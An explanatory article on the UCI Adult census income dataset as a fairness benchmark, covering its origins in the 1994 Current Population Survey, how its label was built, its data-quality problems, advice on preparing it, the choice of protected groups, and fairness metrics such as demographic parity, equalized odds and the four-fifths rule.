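# The UCI Adult income dataset as a test of fairness methods, and its limits as a stand-in for credit decisions

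## What the Adult dataset is and why fairness researchers adopted it

The Adult dataset is a table of 48,842 people who took part in a United States Census Bureau survey in 1994. Each row describes one person in 14 columns, among them age, education, occupation, race and sex. A fifteenth column records whether that person's income was above $50,000 a year. Some papers call it Census Income. Anyone can download it from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository, which has hosted it since 1996.

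The Adult dataset became well known through algorithmic fairness, a field that did not exist when the dataset appeared. Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. These models learn from past records, and where the records reflect discrimination, the predictions tend to repeat it. Since about 2008, computer scientists have been developing methods to measure and reduce this effect. They have tested these methods on Adult more often than on any other tabular dataset. But the people in Adult were not applying for loans, so a method that works on it may not work for a lender.

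### One row and one question

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) lists every column and the values it can take. The row below is an invented example that uses those values to show what a record looks like.

| Column | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| age | 38 | Age in years |
| workclass | Private | Type of employer |
| fnlwgt | 180000 | A weight carried over from the survey |
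| education | Bachelors | Highest level of schooling |
| education-num | 13 | The same level as a number |
| marital-status | Never-married | Marital status |
| occupation | Tech-support | Broad type of job |
| relationship | Not-in-family | Position in the household |
| race | Black | One of five categories |
| sex | Female | Female or Male |
| capital-gain | 0 | Gains on investments, in dollars |
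| capital-loss | 0 | Losses on investments, in dollars |
| hours-per-week | 40 | Usual working hours |
| native-country | United-States | Country of birth |
| income | <=50K | The answer to predict |

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Here it uses the first 14 values, called features, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and predict yes when the score passes a cut-off, often 0.5. The people who prepared Adult split it at random into 32,561 rows for training and 16,281 for testing. The classifier learns how to score from the training rows, which include the answers, then predicts the answers for the test rows, where they are hidden. Its error rate is the share of test rows it gets wrong, and its accuracy is the share it gets right.

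The last column holds the label, which is positive for incomes above $50,000 and negative otherwise. Law or ethics forbids discrimination based on certain characteristics, such as sex or race, which are called protected attributes. Adult has columns for sex, race and age, so a researcher can compare a classifier's results across groups defined by any of the three.

The base rate, the share of a group that has the positive label, matters a great deal in such comparisons. It is just under 24 percent across the whole table, about 30 percent among men and about 11 percent among women. A classifier trained on these rows will therefore predict the positive label far more often for men than for women, even if nobody intended it to.

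A fairness intervention is a change made to shrink a gap of this kind. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio and Moussa, 2026) describes the usual way of dividing interventions, which is by when the change happens. Before training, a researcher can alter the data, for instance by giving more weight to rows from a group that the model tends to misclassify. During training, the researcher can add a penalty for unequal treatment to the quantity that training minimises. After training, the researcher can leave the model as it is and adjust its predictions. To find out which method works best, researchers compare their results on the same data, and a dataset that many people use in this way is called a benchmark.

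### From comparing classifiers to comparing fairness methods

Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi donated the table to the repository in the spring of 1996. The donation record lists both as affiliated with Silicon Graphics, a computer maker with a data mining group. Becker had extracted the records from the census files. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) describes the purpose as measuring how well learning algorithms perform on socially relevant data; discrimination was not the subject.

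The first published study to use Adult, Kohavi's *Scaling Up the Accuracy of Naive-Bayes Classifiers* (1996), included it only because it was large. Kohavi complained that most studies of naive Bayes, a popular method, had used small databases. Naive Bayes treats each column as a separate piece of evidence and adds the evidence up. Its main rival, the decision tree, divides the rows repeatedly according to their values. Kohavi found that on several larger files naive Bayes gained less from extra data than trees did, and proposed a hybrid, NBTree, which divides the rows like a tree and then applies naive Bayes within each final group. Adult was one of the three largest files in the experiment, and on all three NBTree was more accurate than either method alone. By coincidence, the paper's opening example of a classification task is sorting loan applications into "approve" and "disapprove".

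Notes that circulated with the data, preserved as the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, describe Adult as a "Hard domain with a nice number of records" and list error rates for sixteen programs. NBTree was wrong on 14.10 percent of the test rows, the tree program C4.5 on 15.54 percent, and naive Bayes on 16.12 percent. A nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar training row, was wrong on 21.42 percent. A rule that answers no for everybody is wrong about 24 percent of the time, so NBTree made roughly two fifths fewer errors than that rule.

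Accuracy on Adult has changed little since 1996. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that an ordinary logistic regression classifies 85 percent of the rows correctly, about the same as C4.5 did in 1996. Fairness researchers also began measuring the difference in how a classifier treats two groups in the same data.

Fairness researchers experimented with credit data before they adopted Adult. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied when rules that a program extracts from past decisions, such as approvals of credit or benefits, are discriminatory. They found that deleting the protected attributes was not enough to prevent discrimination. Suppose a rule refuses applicants from a certain neighbourhood. The rule doesn't mention race, but anyone who knows that most of the residents belong to one minority can see that it works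 against that minority. They defined this problem, known as redlining, precisely and tested their results on German Credit, a flawed UCI table of 1,000 bank customers whose label concerns how they repaid a loan.

The earliest fairness paper to use Adult, as far as Ding and colleagues could establish, came a year later. *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, by Calders and co-authors, was presented at a data mining workshop in Miami in December 2009. It posed the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute, and many later papers kept that formulation. Adult fits it without adjustment because its sex column and its label each have two values. The move from German Credit to Adult also replaced a label about repayment with one about income, but little in the mathematics depended on the difference.

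*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) did the most to spread the habit. It proposed replacing each person's row with a new description before any classifier uses it. The method learns a set of prototypes, which are typical points in the data, and describes each person by the probability of matching each one. It aims for prototypes that women and men match in the same proportions, that preserve as much of the original rows as possible, and that can still be used to predict income. A classifier that uses only the new descriptions then has little information about who is a woman and who is a man.

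Zemel and colleagues compared this method with two earlier kinds of fairness method and a plain logistic regression on Adult, German Credit and a large set of hospital records. On all three, it reduced discrimination to very low levels and kept accuracy fairly high. In a second experiment on Adult, they removed age from the features and predicted it instead. With the fair descriptions, accuracy fell by less than 7 percent compared with a direct prediction, and the gap between women and men fell by more than 97 percent. Ding and colleagues credit this paper with popularising Adult, and its method became a standard baseline for new proposals.

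Software then made Adult an almost automatic choice. Two open-source packages, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, include it among a handful of standard examples. AI Fairness 360 has a dedicated command for loading Adult and uses the dataset to demonstrate the 2013 method. A newcomer who works through the examples will probably train a first "fair" model on Adult before thinking about which data would suit the question.

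### How widely researchers use it

Several surveys have tried to count how often fairness research uses each dataset, and their figures differ because they searched different sources. Fabris and colleagues searched seven major conferences and some specialist workshops from 2014 to June 2021 for articles with words such as "fair", "bias" or "parity" in the title. After they excluded irrelevant uses of these words, 558 articles remained. Adult appeared 118 times, ahead of COMPAS with 81 and German Credit with 35. (COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, labelled by whether they were arrested again within two years.) The researchers documented 226 datasets in total, more than 100 of which appeared only once.

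About one in five of the 558 articles used Adult, but the 558 include work on faces, text, search results and recommendations, where a census table is of no use. Adult is much more common in the narrower field of interventions on classifiers. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 341 publications, and 77 percent of them used it. The average publication tested its method on only 2.7 of the 81 datasets used across the literature. For many methods, then, something like a third of the evidence that they work comes from Adult. Ding and colleagues searched most widely, using Google Scholar, and found that more than 300 fairness papers had used Adult by 2021. It was then the second most popular of the more than five hundred datasets in the UCI repository, counting uses of any kind.

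Their paper proposed replacements, but researchers have been slow to switch. d'Aloisio and Moussa tested a new search method for balancing fairness against accuracy on five datasets, including Adult, which they described as "widely adopted in the fairness literature". In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models reduce bias in tabular data better than older interventions do. They compared eight methods of each kind, with the small GPT-4o-mini as their main language model, and the older methods did better on both fairness and accuracy. Two of their six test tasks used Adult, one split by sex and the other by race.

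The same paper shows how easily an income label can be used as if it were a decision. Li and colleagues give each dataset a "favorable label": "no default" for a table of credit card customers, "no recidivism" for COMPAS, and an income above $50,000 for Adult. The three labels play the same role in the experiment, although only the first concerns credit.

### Why Adult and not another table

The people who chose Adult wrote down some of the reasons for its success. Others are later guesses found in surveys, a few of which are better than others.

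The best-documented reason researchers chose Adult is that earlier papers had used it. Zemel and colleagues already referred to "standard datasets" in 2013. They cited previous work for their choice of gender as the sensitive feature in Adult, and they measured accuracy and discrimination because the two methods they wanted to beat had reported both. One of the works they cite for the choice of gender, Kohavi's 1996 paper, is about accuracy and singles out no protected attribute, so the real precedent was the fairness research of 2009 to 2011. Li and colleagues likewise justify their selection by calling the datasets "well-established benchmarks". This reasoning is sound but limited. An author with a new method has to show that it improves on the old ones, and the easiest way is to test it on the same data.

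The other reason authors give for using Adult is its protected attributes. Li and colleagues point out that their datasets cover sex, race and age, the three attributes that researchers study most. For part of their study, d'Aloisio and Moussa needed data with two protected attributes to look at groups such as Black women, so they kept only Adult, COMPAS and German Credit from their five datasets. Ding and colleagues write that the presence of sensitive attributes contributed to the original choice of Adult in 2009, but they don't quote the people who made that choice, so the evidence is second-hand.

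Fabris and colleagues suggest that the three leading datasets probably owe their position to a few early, influential works. Researchers then had a clear incentive to study new problems on the same data, and each new study made the datasets more established. They add that using a familiar dataset signals to reviewers that an author knows the customs of the field and did not make up data to suit the algorithm. In their view, the real merit of these datasets is that they come from human processes, include protected attributes and have different base rates across groups.

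Adult makes a rewarding test because its base rates differ by sex. A perfectly accurate classifier would predict a high income for about 30 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women, so a gap of some 19 percentage points exists before any model makes a mistake. An intervention that closes this gap produces a large and visible improvement. If 24 percent of both men and women had high incomes, a perfectly accurate classifier would already predict high incomes at the same rate for both groups, leaving no gap to close. No author seems to have given this as the reason for choosing Adult, but it is hard to believe that it played no part.

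Adult is also attractive because it is large and free. Kohavi wanted a large file, and a fairness researcher who splits the rows by sex, then by label, then into training and test sets needs one even more. The current licence lets anyone share and adapt the data with credit to the source. The table below compares Adult with its competitors, using dataset descriptions from Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, and the number of interventions that researchers had tested on each dataset according to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023).

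| Dataset | Rows | Positive to negative labels | Protected attributes | Label | Interventions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 1 : 3.03 | Sex, race, age | Income | 32 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 2.33 : 1 | Sex, age | Credit score | 15 |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | 1 : 1.20 | Race, sex | New offence within two years | 9 |
| Dutch Census | 60,420 | 1 : 1.10 | Sex | Occupation | 8 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 1 : 7.55 | Age, marital status | Opening a deposit account | 6 |
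| Credit card clients | 30,000 | 1 : 3.52 | Sex, marital status, education | Missed payment | 1 |
| KDD Census-Income | 299,285 | 1 : 15.30 | Sex, race | Income | 1 |

Practical reasons seem enough to explain why researchers preferred Adult to German Credit and COMPAS, which are much smaller, and to the Dutch census table, which has no race column. They don't explain the neglect of KDD Census-Income as well. It is a close relative of Adult, and Kohavi co-created both. It is free, includes sex, race and income, and has six times as many rows, yet researchers had tested only one intervention on it, against 32 on Adult. Its labels are more lopsided, with one positive for every fifteen negatives, which makes it harder to work with, but it is hard to attribute a gap that large to the properties of the data. The credit card table had also attracted only one intervention, although it is large, includes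 sex, has labels about as balanced as Adult's, and records whether people paid what they owed.

Researchers therefore seem to have adopted Adult mainly because earlier papers had used it, with size and protected attributes determining only which datasets were candidates in 2009. That reason depends heavily on results being comparable between papers, and they are less comparable than the shared name suggests, because two papers that report a score "on Adult" may have trained their models on different tables. Li and colleagues list the dataset with 48,842 rows. Zemel and colleagues used 45,222, the number left after removing every row with a missing value. d'Aloisio and Moussa also list 45,222 rows, but with 99 features instead of 14.

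## Preparing the data and knowing its faults

Anyone who compares methods on Adult first has to decide which rows to keep, which columns to give the model and how to handle missing values. The official description gives the source only as the "1994 Census database", but the underlying survey has much fuller documentation, which helps with most of these decisions. The documentation also shows that the label does not measure quite what its name suggests.

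### The survey behind the table

Adult comes from the 1994 Current Population Survey (CPS), not from the full census, which the United States takes every ten years. The CPS is a monthly survey of about 57,000 households, used to calculate the official unemployment rate. Each March, interviewers add a supplement on work and income in the previous year.

Ding and colleagues identified this source by rebuilding the table. They found the March 1994 supplement through the documentation of KDD Census-Income, a larger relative of Adult. The supplement contained more than 400 candidate variables, and none were named in Adult's documentation, so they worked through Adult's columns one at a time. For each column, they searched for likely variables, translated the census codes into Adult's categories, and checked whether every row in Adult exactly matched a row in the census file on that column and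 all those already matched.

Thirteen of the 15 columns passed this test. The native-country column came very close, and only fnlwgt had no good match. Each new column had to fit with all the earlier ones, so the agreement is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers then applied Adult's inclusion rules as far as they could and obtained 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult has. They think the extra rows appeared because Becker had used fnlwgt to select records and they could not. Their version, IPUMS Adult, keeps each income in dollars, so users can change the income threshold.

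### Whom the filters leave out

In their codebook, Kohavi and Becker give four conditions that a record had to meet.

| Condition | Meaning | Who is missing as a result |
|---|---|---|
| AAGE > 16 | Aged 17 or over | Children and 16-year-olds |
| AGI > 100 | Adjusted gross income above $100 | People with a loss or almost no taxable income |
| AFNLWGT > 1 | Survey weight above 1 | People who count for almost nothing in the survey's estimates |
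| HRSWK > 0 | Usual weekly hours above zero | People who did no work in the previous year |

The condition on hours probably removes the most people. The Census Bureau's data dictionary, *Current Population Survey, March/April 1994 Match File* (2001), defines HRSWK as the usual weekly hours in the weeks a person worked during the previous year. The condition therefore excludes most pensioners, however large their pensions, along with full-time carers, many students and people who were unemployed all year. The purpose of the weight condition is less clear, but it may have removed some people in the roughly 2,500 extra Hispanic households that the March sample includes and the Bureau leaves out of its monthly estimates.

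Adult is a sample of people who worked and had taxable income. It does not represent American adults in general, although the original survey was designed to represent the population outside institutions.

### What the label measures

The codebook also shows that the income variable Kohavi and Becker cut at $50,000, when they "Discretized agrossincome into two ranges", is adjusted gross income. This figure from the American tax return is taxable income before tax, minus certain items such as retirement contributions and alimony paid. They did not use the census file's separate field for total income. Income is not one of the two exceptions that Ding and colleagues list in their appendix, so the label is among the columns they matched exactly.

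The Census Bureau produces this figure with a tax model, according to IPUMS CPS, which distributes the survey's data to researchers. The model simulates a tax return for each filer, using the survey answers and outside sources such as statistics from the tax authority. Interviewers did not ask people for the figure itself, so Adult's label is an estimate built on the answers people gave to other questions.

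The income data in Adult are from 1993. The Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey* (1995), the official record of the March 1994 file, states that employment and income data refer to the preceding year and demographic data to the time of the survey. Someone who married in January 1994 would therefore appear in Adult as married, but with their income from 1993, when they were still single.

The survey answers also contain errors. Fabris and colleagues point out that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, which would put some of those who earn just over $50,000 in the negative class. When people did not answer an income question, the Bureau filled in the answer of someone with similar demographic and economic characteristics, a method called hot-deck imputation. An imputed income is therefore likely to be more typical of its group than the true one, which may make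 the label easier to predict than real income would be. The census file flags imputed values, including some for sex and race, but Adult omits the flags, so its users cannot tell which values were reported and which were imputed.

### Why only a third of the rows are women

About 33 percent of the people in Adult are women, although women made up nearly half of American workers in 1993. The condition on hours therefore cannot explain the shortage, and the tax model is a better explanation.

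Married couples in the United States usually file a joint return, which has a single adjusted gross income for both spouses. IPUMS CPS's *CAPGAIN*, which documents another output of the tax model, defines a capital gain as belonging to an individual or to a filing unit such as a married couple. In the unharmonised version of that variable, *UH_CPGAIN_A1*, the value comes from the head of the filing unit. If the Bureau stored adjusted gross income only on the head's record, a couple's whole income would usually appear on the husband's record. His wife would appear to have none, and the $100 filter would remove her record.

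The counts in Adult fit well with the inference that a married person's label reflects the couple's combined income. The training file contains 13,193 husbands and only 1,568 wives. About 45 percent of the husbands and about 48 percent of the wives have the positive label. The median income was around $26,000 at the time, so it is much more plausible that nearly half of the couples earned more than $50,000 together than that nearly half of these wives did individually.

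If the explanation is right, the label often records what a couple earned, which affects the gap between men and women that fairness researchers measure. Among people who are neither husbands nor wives, about 9 percent of men and 5 percent of women have the positive label, a gap of four percentage points, compared with 19 in the whole table. Some of the larger gap reflects real differences in earnings, because married men tend to be older and earn more than single men. But part of the gap that interventions close on Adult probably comes from the way the Bureau recorded joint returns.

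The shortage of women also varies by race and age. In the training file, women are 31 percent of the White people but 50 percent of the Black people, and they are on average two and a half years younger than the men. Plečko and Meinshausen, who study causal approaches to fairness, identified these links between sex, age and race as sampling bias. The missing wives could explain both links, since young women and Black women were less likely to be married. Any comparison of men with women in Adult therefore also reflects differences in age and race. Weighting the rows cannot correct this, because the survey weights do not account for the filters that Becker applied afterwards.

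### Columns that need a decision

Many users give fnlwgt to the model as if it described the person. It is short for "final weight", the number of people in the population each respondent represents. The Bureau adjusts these weights until the survey's totals agree with independent population estimates for each state and for groups defined by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. People with similar characteristics therefore have similar weights, but only within a state, and Adult has no column for the state. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a textbook, reports a correlation of -0.01 between fnlwgt and the label in the training file and advises against using fnlwgt as a feature. Weighting the training rows changes the share of positive labels only from 24.1 to 23.9 percent.

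The fnlwgt column needs care even when used as a weight. Its values average about 190,000, and if each row stood for that many people, Adult would represent some nine billion. The values seem to have lost a decimal point before their last two digits, and dividing by 100 gives a more plausible 93 million. Ding and colleagues compared the column with every weight in the IPUMS data and found no exact match. A researcher who wants population estimates should use the original survey, whose weights are properly documented.

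The education-num column repeats education as a rank from 1 (preschool) to 16 (doctorate), so one of the two columns is enough. The rank suits models that need numbers, but it is not a count of years. A bachelor's degree has rank 13, although it usually takes 16 years of schooling. A linear model that includes both columns splits the effect of education between two sets of coefficients, which makes either set hard to interpret alone.

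The Bureau records capital gains above $99,999 as $99,999, which Fabris and colleagues describe as a way of protecting people's identities. A capital-gain value of $99,999 therefore means "at least this much", and a model that treats it as exact will underestimate the largest gains. Combining Adult with the IPUMS version can also cause errors, because IPUMS uses 99,997 for the ceiling and 99,999 for people to whom the variable doesn't apply.

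The second problem is more serious. Adjusted gross income includes capital gains, as a reply in the IPUMS user forum confirms (*Disposition of INCCAPG in previous years*), so this feature is part of the label. A gain of $60,000 almost guarantees a positive label. Machine learning researchers call it leakage when a model's inputs contain part of the answer. Most people in Adult have no capital gains, so the effect on overall accuracy is limited, but a careful test should include a run without the column.

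### Missing values

Adult marks missing values with a question mark. Workclass has 2,799 of them, occupation has 2,809 and native-country has 857. About 7 percent of rows have at least one missing value. Many researchers delete these rows, which changes the data.

| | All rows | Complete rows | Rows deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training file | 32,561 | 30,162 | 2,399 |
| Test file | 16,281 | 15,060 | 1,221 |
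| Total | 48,842 | 45,222 | 3,620 |
| Positive share | 23.93% | 24.78% | about 13% |

The last figure, which follows from the other two, shows that people in the deleted rows have the positive label only about half as often as everyone else. Deleting these rows also lowers the accuracy of a rule that always predicts the negative label, from 76.07 to 75.22 percent. Some new methods improve on old ones by less than that, so comparing a paper that used all the rows with one that used only the complete rows can easily mislead.

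Most of the gaps seem to come from the interview schedule described in the census dictionary, though Fabris and colleagues suggest recording problems or people who could not remember. Interviewers recorded the type of employer for everyone who had a job or was looking for one, but for people outside the labour force they did so only in the fourth and eighth of the household's monthly interviews. Someone who worked in 1993 but had retired or returned to college by March 1994 would therefore meet the condition on hours but often have no workclass or occupation. Ten rows combine the workclass "Never-worked" with positive weekly hours, which makes sense only if the two columns describe different periods.

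If this is right, the question mark in these two columns is information about the person, and keeping it as its own category preserves that information. Filling the gap with the most common value would record many retired people and students as private-sector employees. Deleting the rows is defensible when reproducing an earlier paper that did so, but it removes people with a weak connection to work, who are not spread evenly across ages.

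Some of the question marks in native-country evidently replace a birthplace that the person had given. To match every row, Ding and colleagues had to treat the census codes for Russia and Guyana as "unknown", and they found no reason for it. Two other values seem to have lost their second word. "South" is almost certainly South Korea, and "Hong" is Hong Kong.

### The fixed split and the different copies

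Using the training and test files as Kohavi and Becker supplied them makes a result easier to compare with earlier ones. But a single split gives only one estimate of each score, and a small difference between two methods may reflect which rows landed in the test file. Ding and colleagues recommend k-fold cross-validation for their own datasets, including IPUMS Adult. In this procedure, the researcher divides the data into several parts, tests on each part after training on the rest, and averages the scores.

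The training and test files have no header line, and a space follows each comma, so a program that does not strip the spaces will fail to recognise question marks as missing values. The labels in the test file also end with a full stop. A program that joins the files without removing it will find four classes instead of two.

Many people skip these steps by loading a prepared copy, but the copies differ. PyTorch Frame's *Source code for torch_frame.datasets.adult_census_income* loads only the 32,561 training rows, with 12 feature columns instead of 14, and lists the share of missing values as zero. Torch Uncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.classification.tabular.adult* keeps the original split, drops fnlwgt and fills in missing values. The fairness package Responsibly reads both files and treats question marks as missing. OpenML, a public collection of datasets, has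 more than one version, and one of them, *Income_Adult_Predictor*, keeps the question mark as an ordinary category.

Encoding adds another difference, in the number of features. Most models need numbers, so researchers often replace a column of categories with a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each category. This turns Adult's 14 features into the 99 that d'Aloisio and Moussa list.

### A preparation checklist

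1. Download the two original files, or record the name and version of any prepared copy.
2. Strip the spaces and the full stops from the labels, then check for 32,561 and 16,281 rows and exactly two classes.
3. Remove fnlwgt from the features.
4. Keep either education or education-num.
5. Treat a capital gain of 99,999 as a ceiling, and run the test once without the capital-gain and capital-loss columns.
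6. Keep the question marks as a category unless the aim is to reproduce a paper that deleted them. In either case, report the number of rows and the positive share.
7. If a method fills in missing values or rescales columns, compute the necessary quantities from the training rows only.
8. Do not delete rows that become identical once fnlwgt is gone. Most of them describe different people.
9. Report the gap between men and women separately for married and unmarried people, because the label may record a couple's joint income.
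10. Describe the label as estimated adjusted gross income in 1993, and publish the code that prepared the table.

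## Choosing the protected groups and measuring the gap between them

To run a fairness test on Adult, a researcher has to decide how to divide the people in the dataset into groups and which difference between the groups to measure. Both decisions change the result, and many researchers simply copy them from an earlier paper.

### The protected attributes in Adult

Sex is the easiest attribute to use. Adult has 32,650 men and 16,192 women, and the column has two values and no gaps.

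Race has five values. According to Fabris and colleagues, 85.5 percent of people are White, 9.6 percent Black, 3.1 percent Asian or Pacific Islander, 1.0 percent American Indian or Eskimo, and 0.8 percent of other races. People reported their own race but had to choose from the Census Bureau's list, which is now dated. A tutorial on Adult by the CDEI, a British government body for data ethics, calls some of the categories inappropriate and suggests replacing "Eskimo" with terms such as Native American or Alaska Native. People of Middle Eastern or North African origin have no category of their own because the US government classed them as white. Adult also omits Hispanic origin, although the survey recorded it, so researchers can't use the dataset to compare Hispanic people with others.

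Age runs from 17 to 90, and most methods need it divided into groups. Le Quy and colleagues follow earlier work in comparing people aged 25 to 60 with a protected group of everyone younger or older, which contains 22.5 percent of the complete rows. That group consists of students, young workers and people near retirement, who tend to earn less. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, divides the rows at 40 because American law protects workers above roughly that age from discrimination. The protected group then consists of people in mid-career or later, who have the positive label more often than younger people do.

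At least one study treats native country and marital status as protected, and lending law also covers marital status. Native country has 41 values, but about 90 percent of the people were born in the United States. Mexico comes next with 951 people, and the Netherlands has one. Marital status has seven values. The relationship column has six, and two of them, "Husband" and "Wife", reveal the sex of most married people.

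Adult has no column for religion, disability, sexual orientation or gender identity. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 36 tabular datasets and 142 articles that used them. None of the datasets recorded religion. Three had information about disability or health, but none of the articles used it as a protected attribute. Privacy law partly explains these gaps, since European rules restrict the use of data on religion and health. Simson and colleagues also think that researchers study the attributes that are easiest to obtain, and that later work follows their choices.

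### What disappears when race has two values

The table below shows the number of people in Adult's training file by race and sex, and the share of each group with the positive label.

| Race | Men | Positive | Women | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19,174 | 31.8% | 8,642 | 11.9% |
| Black | 1,569 | 18.9% | 1,555 | 5.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 693 | 33.6% | 346 | 12.4% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 192 | 12.5% | 119 | 10.1% |
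| Other | 162 | 11.7% | 109 | 5.5% |

Most researchers reduce the five races to white and non-white. In the full dataset, non-white people make up 14.5 percent of the rows, and Barach gives their base rate as 15.3 percent, against 25.4 percent for white people. But 15.3 percent is an average of very different groups. The base rate is 26.9 percent among Asian people and Pacific Islanders, slightly higher than among white people, and about 12 percent in each of the other three groups. Without Asian people and Pacific Islanders, the gap between white and non-white people would be 13 percentage points instead of 10. An intervention could close much of the ten-point gap by predicting high incomes for more Asian men, who already have the highest base rate in the table, without helping Black people.

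Some researchers group the races differently. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) places Asian people and Pacific Islanders with white people in a "privileged" group. This division fits the incomes in Adult better, but results based on it are not comparable with those based on a split between white and non-white people.

Combining race with sex can still hide differences between racial groups if race has only two values. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) tests a method on four groups: white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. In the training file, 7.1 percent of non-white women have the positive label. The rate is well below that for Black women and well above it for Asian women, so a method that treats all non-white women as one group could miss that the rate for Asian women is more than twice the rate for Black women.

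Researchers who use COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, have the same habit. Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 publications handled race in that dataset. Only one kept all six categories. Thirty-eight discarded some groups and 20 merged them, and 53 ended up with two. Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers do this partly because many methods are easier to apply and compare with two groups. They argue that it sets a bad example for people who build real systems, since the groups that disappear are always the smaller ones.

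Small sample sizes are also a legitimate reason to merge groups. Only six of the 109 women in the "Other" category of the training file have the positive label, so one changed prediction moves the share of high earners a model correctly identifies among them by 17 percentage points. Merging hides this uncertainty without removing it. It would be better to report every group's size and base rate, measure gaps separately for White, Black and Asian people, and say that the two smallest groups are too small for firm conclusions.

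### Four measures and their formulas

In the formulas below, Y is the label and Ŷ is the model's prediction. Both equal 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. P(Ŷ = 1 | women) is the share of women for whom the model predicts a high income.

Demographic parity, which some papers call statistical parity, holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | men).

The model must predict a high income for the same share of each group, regardless of what people in the group actually earn. Researchers usually report the difference between the two shares. Le Quy and colleagues subtract the women's share from the men's, while Barach does the reverse, so the same gap has opposite signs in their papers.

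The disparate impact ratio divides the same two shares:

P(Ŷ = 1 | women) / P(Ŷ = 1 | men).

A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts a high income half as often for women as for men. Replacing Ŷ with Y gives the ratio in the data itself.

Equal opportunity looks only at people who really have high incomes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | women, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | men, Y = 1).

Each side is a true positive rate, the share of a group's high earners that the model correctly identifies. A model could predict high incomes for far more men than women and still meet this condition, as long as it misses the same share of high earners in both groups.

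Equalized odds adds a second equation, for people with low incomes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | women, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | men, Y = 0).

These are false positive rates. Under equalized odds, a person's chance of a wrong prediction depends on their true income but not on their sex. Le Quy and colleagues add the absolute gaps in the true positive and false positive rates to get a single score from 0 to 2. The Fairlearn package by default reports the larger of the two gaps, which cannot exceed 1. A score of 0.2 can therefore mean different things in different papers.

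On Adult, a useful model cannot satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity. Suppose a model has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, both the same for men and women. The share of a group that it predicts positive is then

t × base rate + f × (1 − base rate),

and the difference between men and women is

(t − f) × (men's base rate − women's base rate).

A model that predicts a high income for 60 percent of high earners and 5 percent of low earners, among both men and women, satisfies equalized odds exactly. Yet it predicts a high income for 21.7 percent of men and only 11.0 percent of women, a disparate impact ratio of 0.51. Those two percentages would be equal only if men and women in Adult were equally likely to have high incomes, which they are not, or if the model predicted high incomes for low earners as often as for high earners, which would make it worthless.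 Anyone who tests a method on Adult therefore has to decide whether equalized odds or equal prediction rates matter more.

### The sex gap worked by hand

Of the 32,650 men in the data, 9,918 have the positive label, or 30.4 percent. Of the 16,192 women, 1,769 have it, or 10.9 percent. The difference is 19.5 percentage points, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.36.

Unlike the difference, the ratio depends on which label counts as the good one. If a researcher compares low incomes instead of high ones, the shares are 69.6 percent of men and 89.1 percent of women. The difference is still 19.5 points, but the smaller share divided by the larger is 0.78. Researchers who report only a ratio should therefore state which outcome they counted.

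Researchers often compare the ratio with 0.8, a figure from American employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the group selected most often. If an employer hires 30 percent of male applicants, for example, it should hire at least 24 percent of female applicants. A lower rate is a warning sign that the selection procedure needs a closer look. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) traces the rule to California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. Federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection.

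Adult falls far short of this line. For a ratio of 0.8, 3,935 women would need the positive label, more than twice the actual number. But the comparison has little legal meaning, because the rule concerns people who applied to an employer and Adult does not record applications. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to using the rule as a general test of fairness. They argue that it is only one part of the law on disparate impact, and that computer scientists took it out of its legal context, named a metric after the whole doctrine and built it into popular software. On Adult, 0.8 is best treated as a conventional reference point, and a model that reaches it has not passed any legal test.

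### How certain the gap is, and what models do to it

Besse and colleagues criticise papers that report a disparate impact ratio without a measure of its precision. They derive a formula for a confidence interval and apply it to Adult. For sex, the ratio is 0.3597, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3428 to 0.3765. For ethnic origin, which they reduce to Caucasian and non-Caucasian, it is 0.6006, with an interval from 0.5662 to 0.6350.

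A short calculation reproduces the first interval. With p for each group's base rate, the standard error is approximately

ratio × √[(1 − p women) / high-earning women + (1 − p men) / high-earning men].

The standard error for sex is 0.0086, so the 95% confidence interval extends 0.017 on either side of the ratio. Most of the error comes from the group with fewer high earners. Adult has 1,769 high-earning women but 1,080 high-earning non-white people, so the interval for ethnic origin is about twice as wide.

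Both intervals lie far below 0.8, so chance cannot explain either gap. It might explain a gap in a smaller dataset. On German Credit, which has 1,000 rows, Besse and colleagues found a ratio of 0.77 for origin, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87. Because that interval includes values above 0.8, the data don't establish a breach of the four-fifths rule, although a paper that reported only 0.77 would seem to show one.

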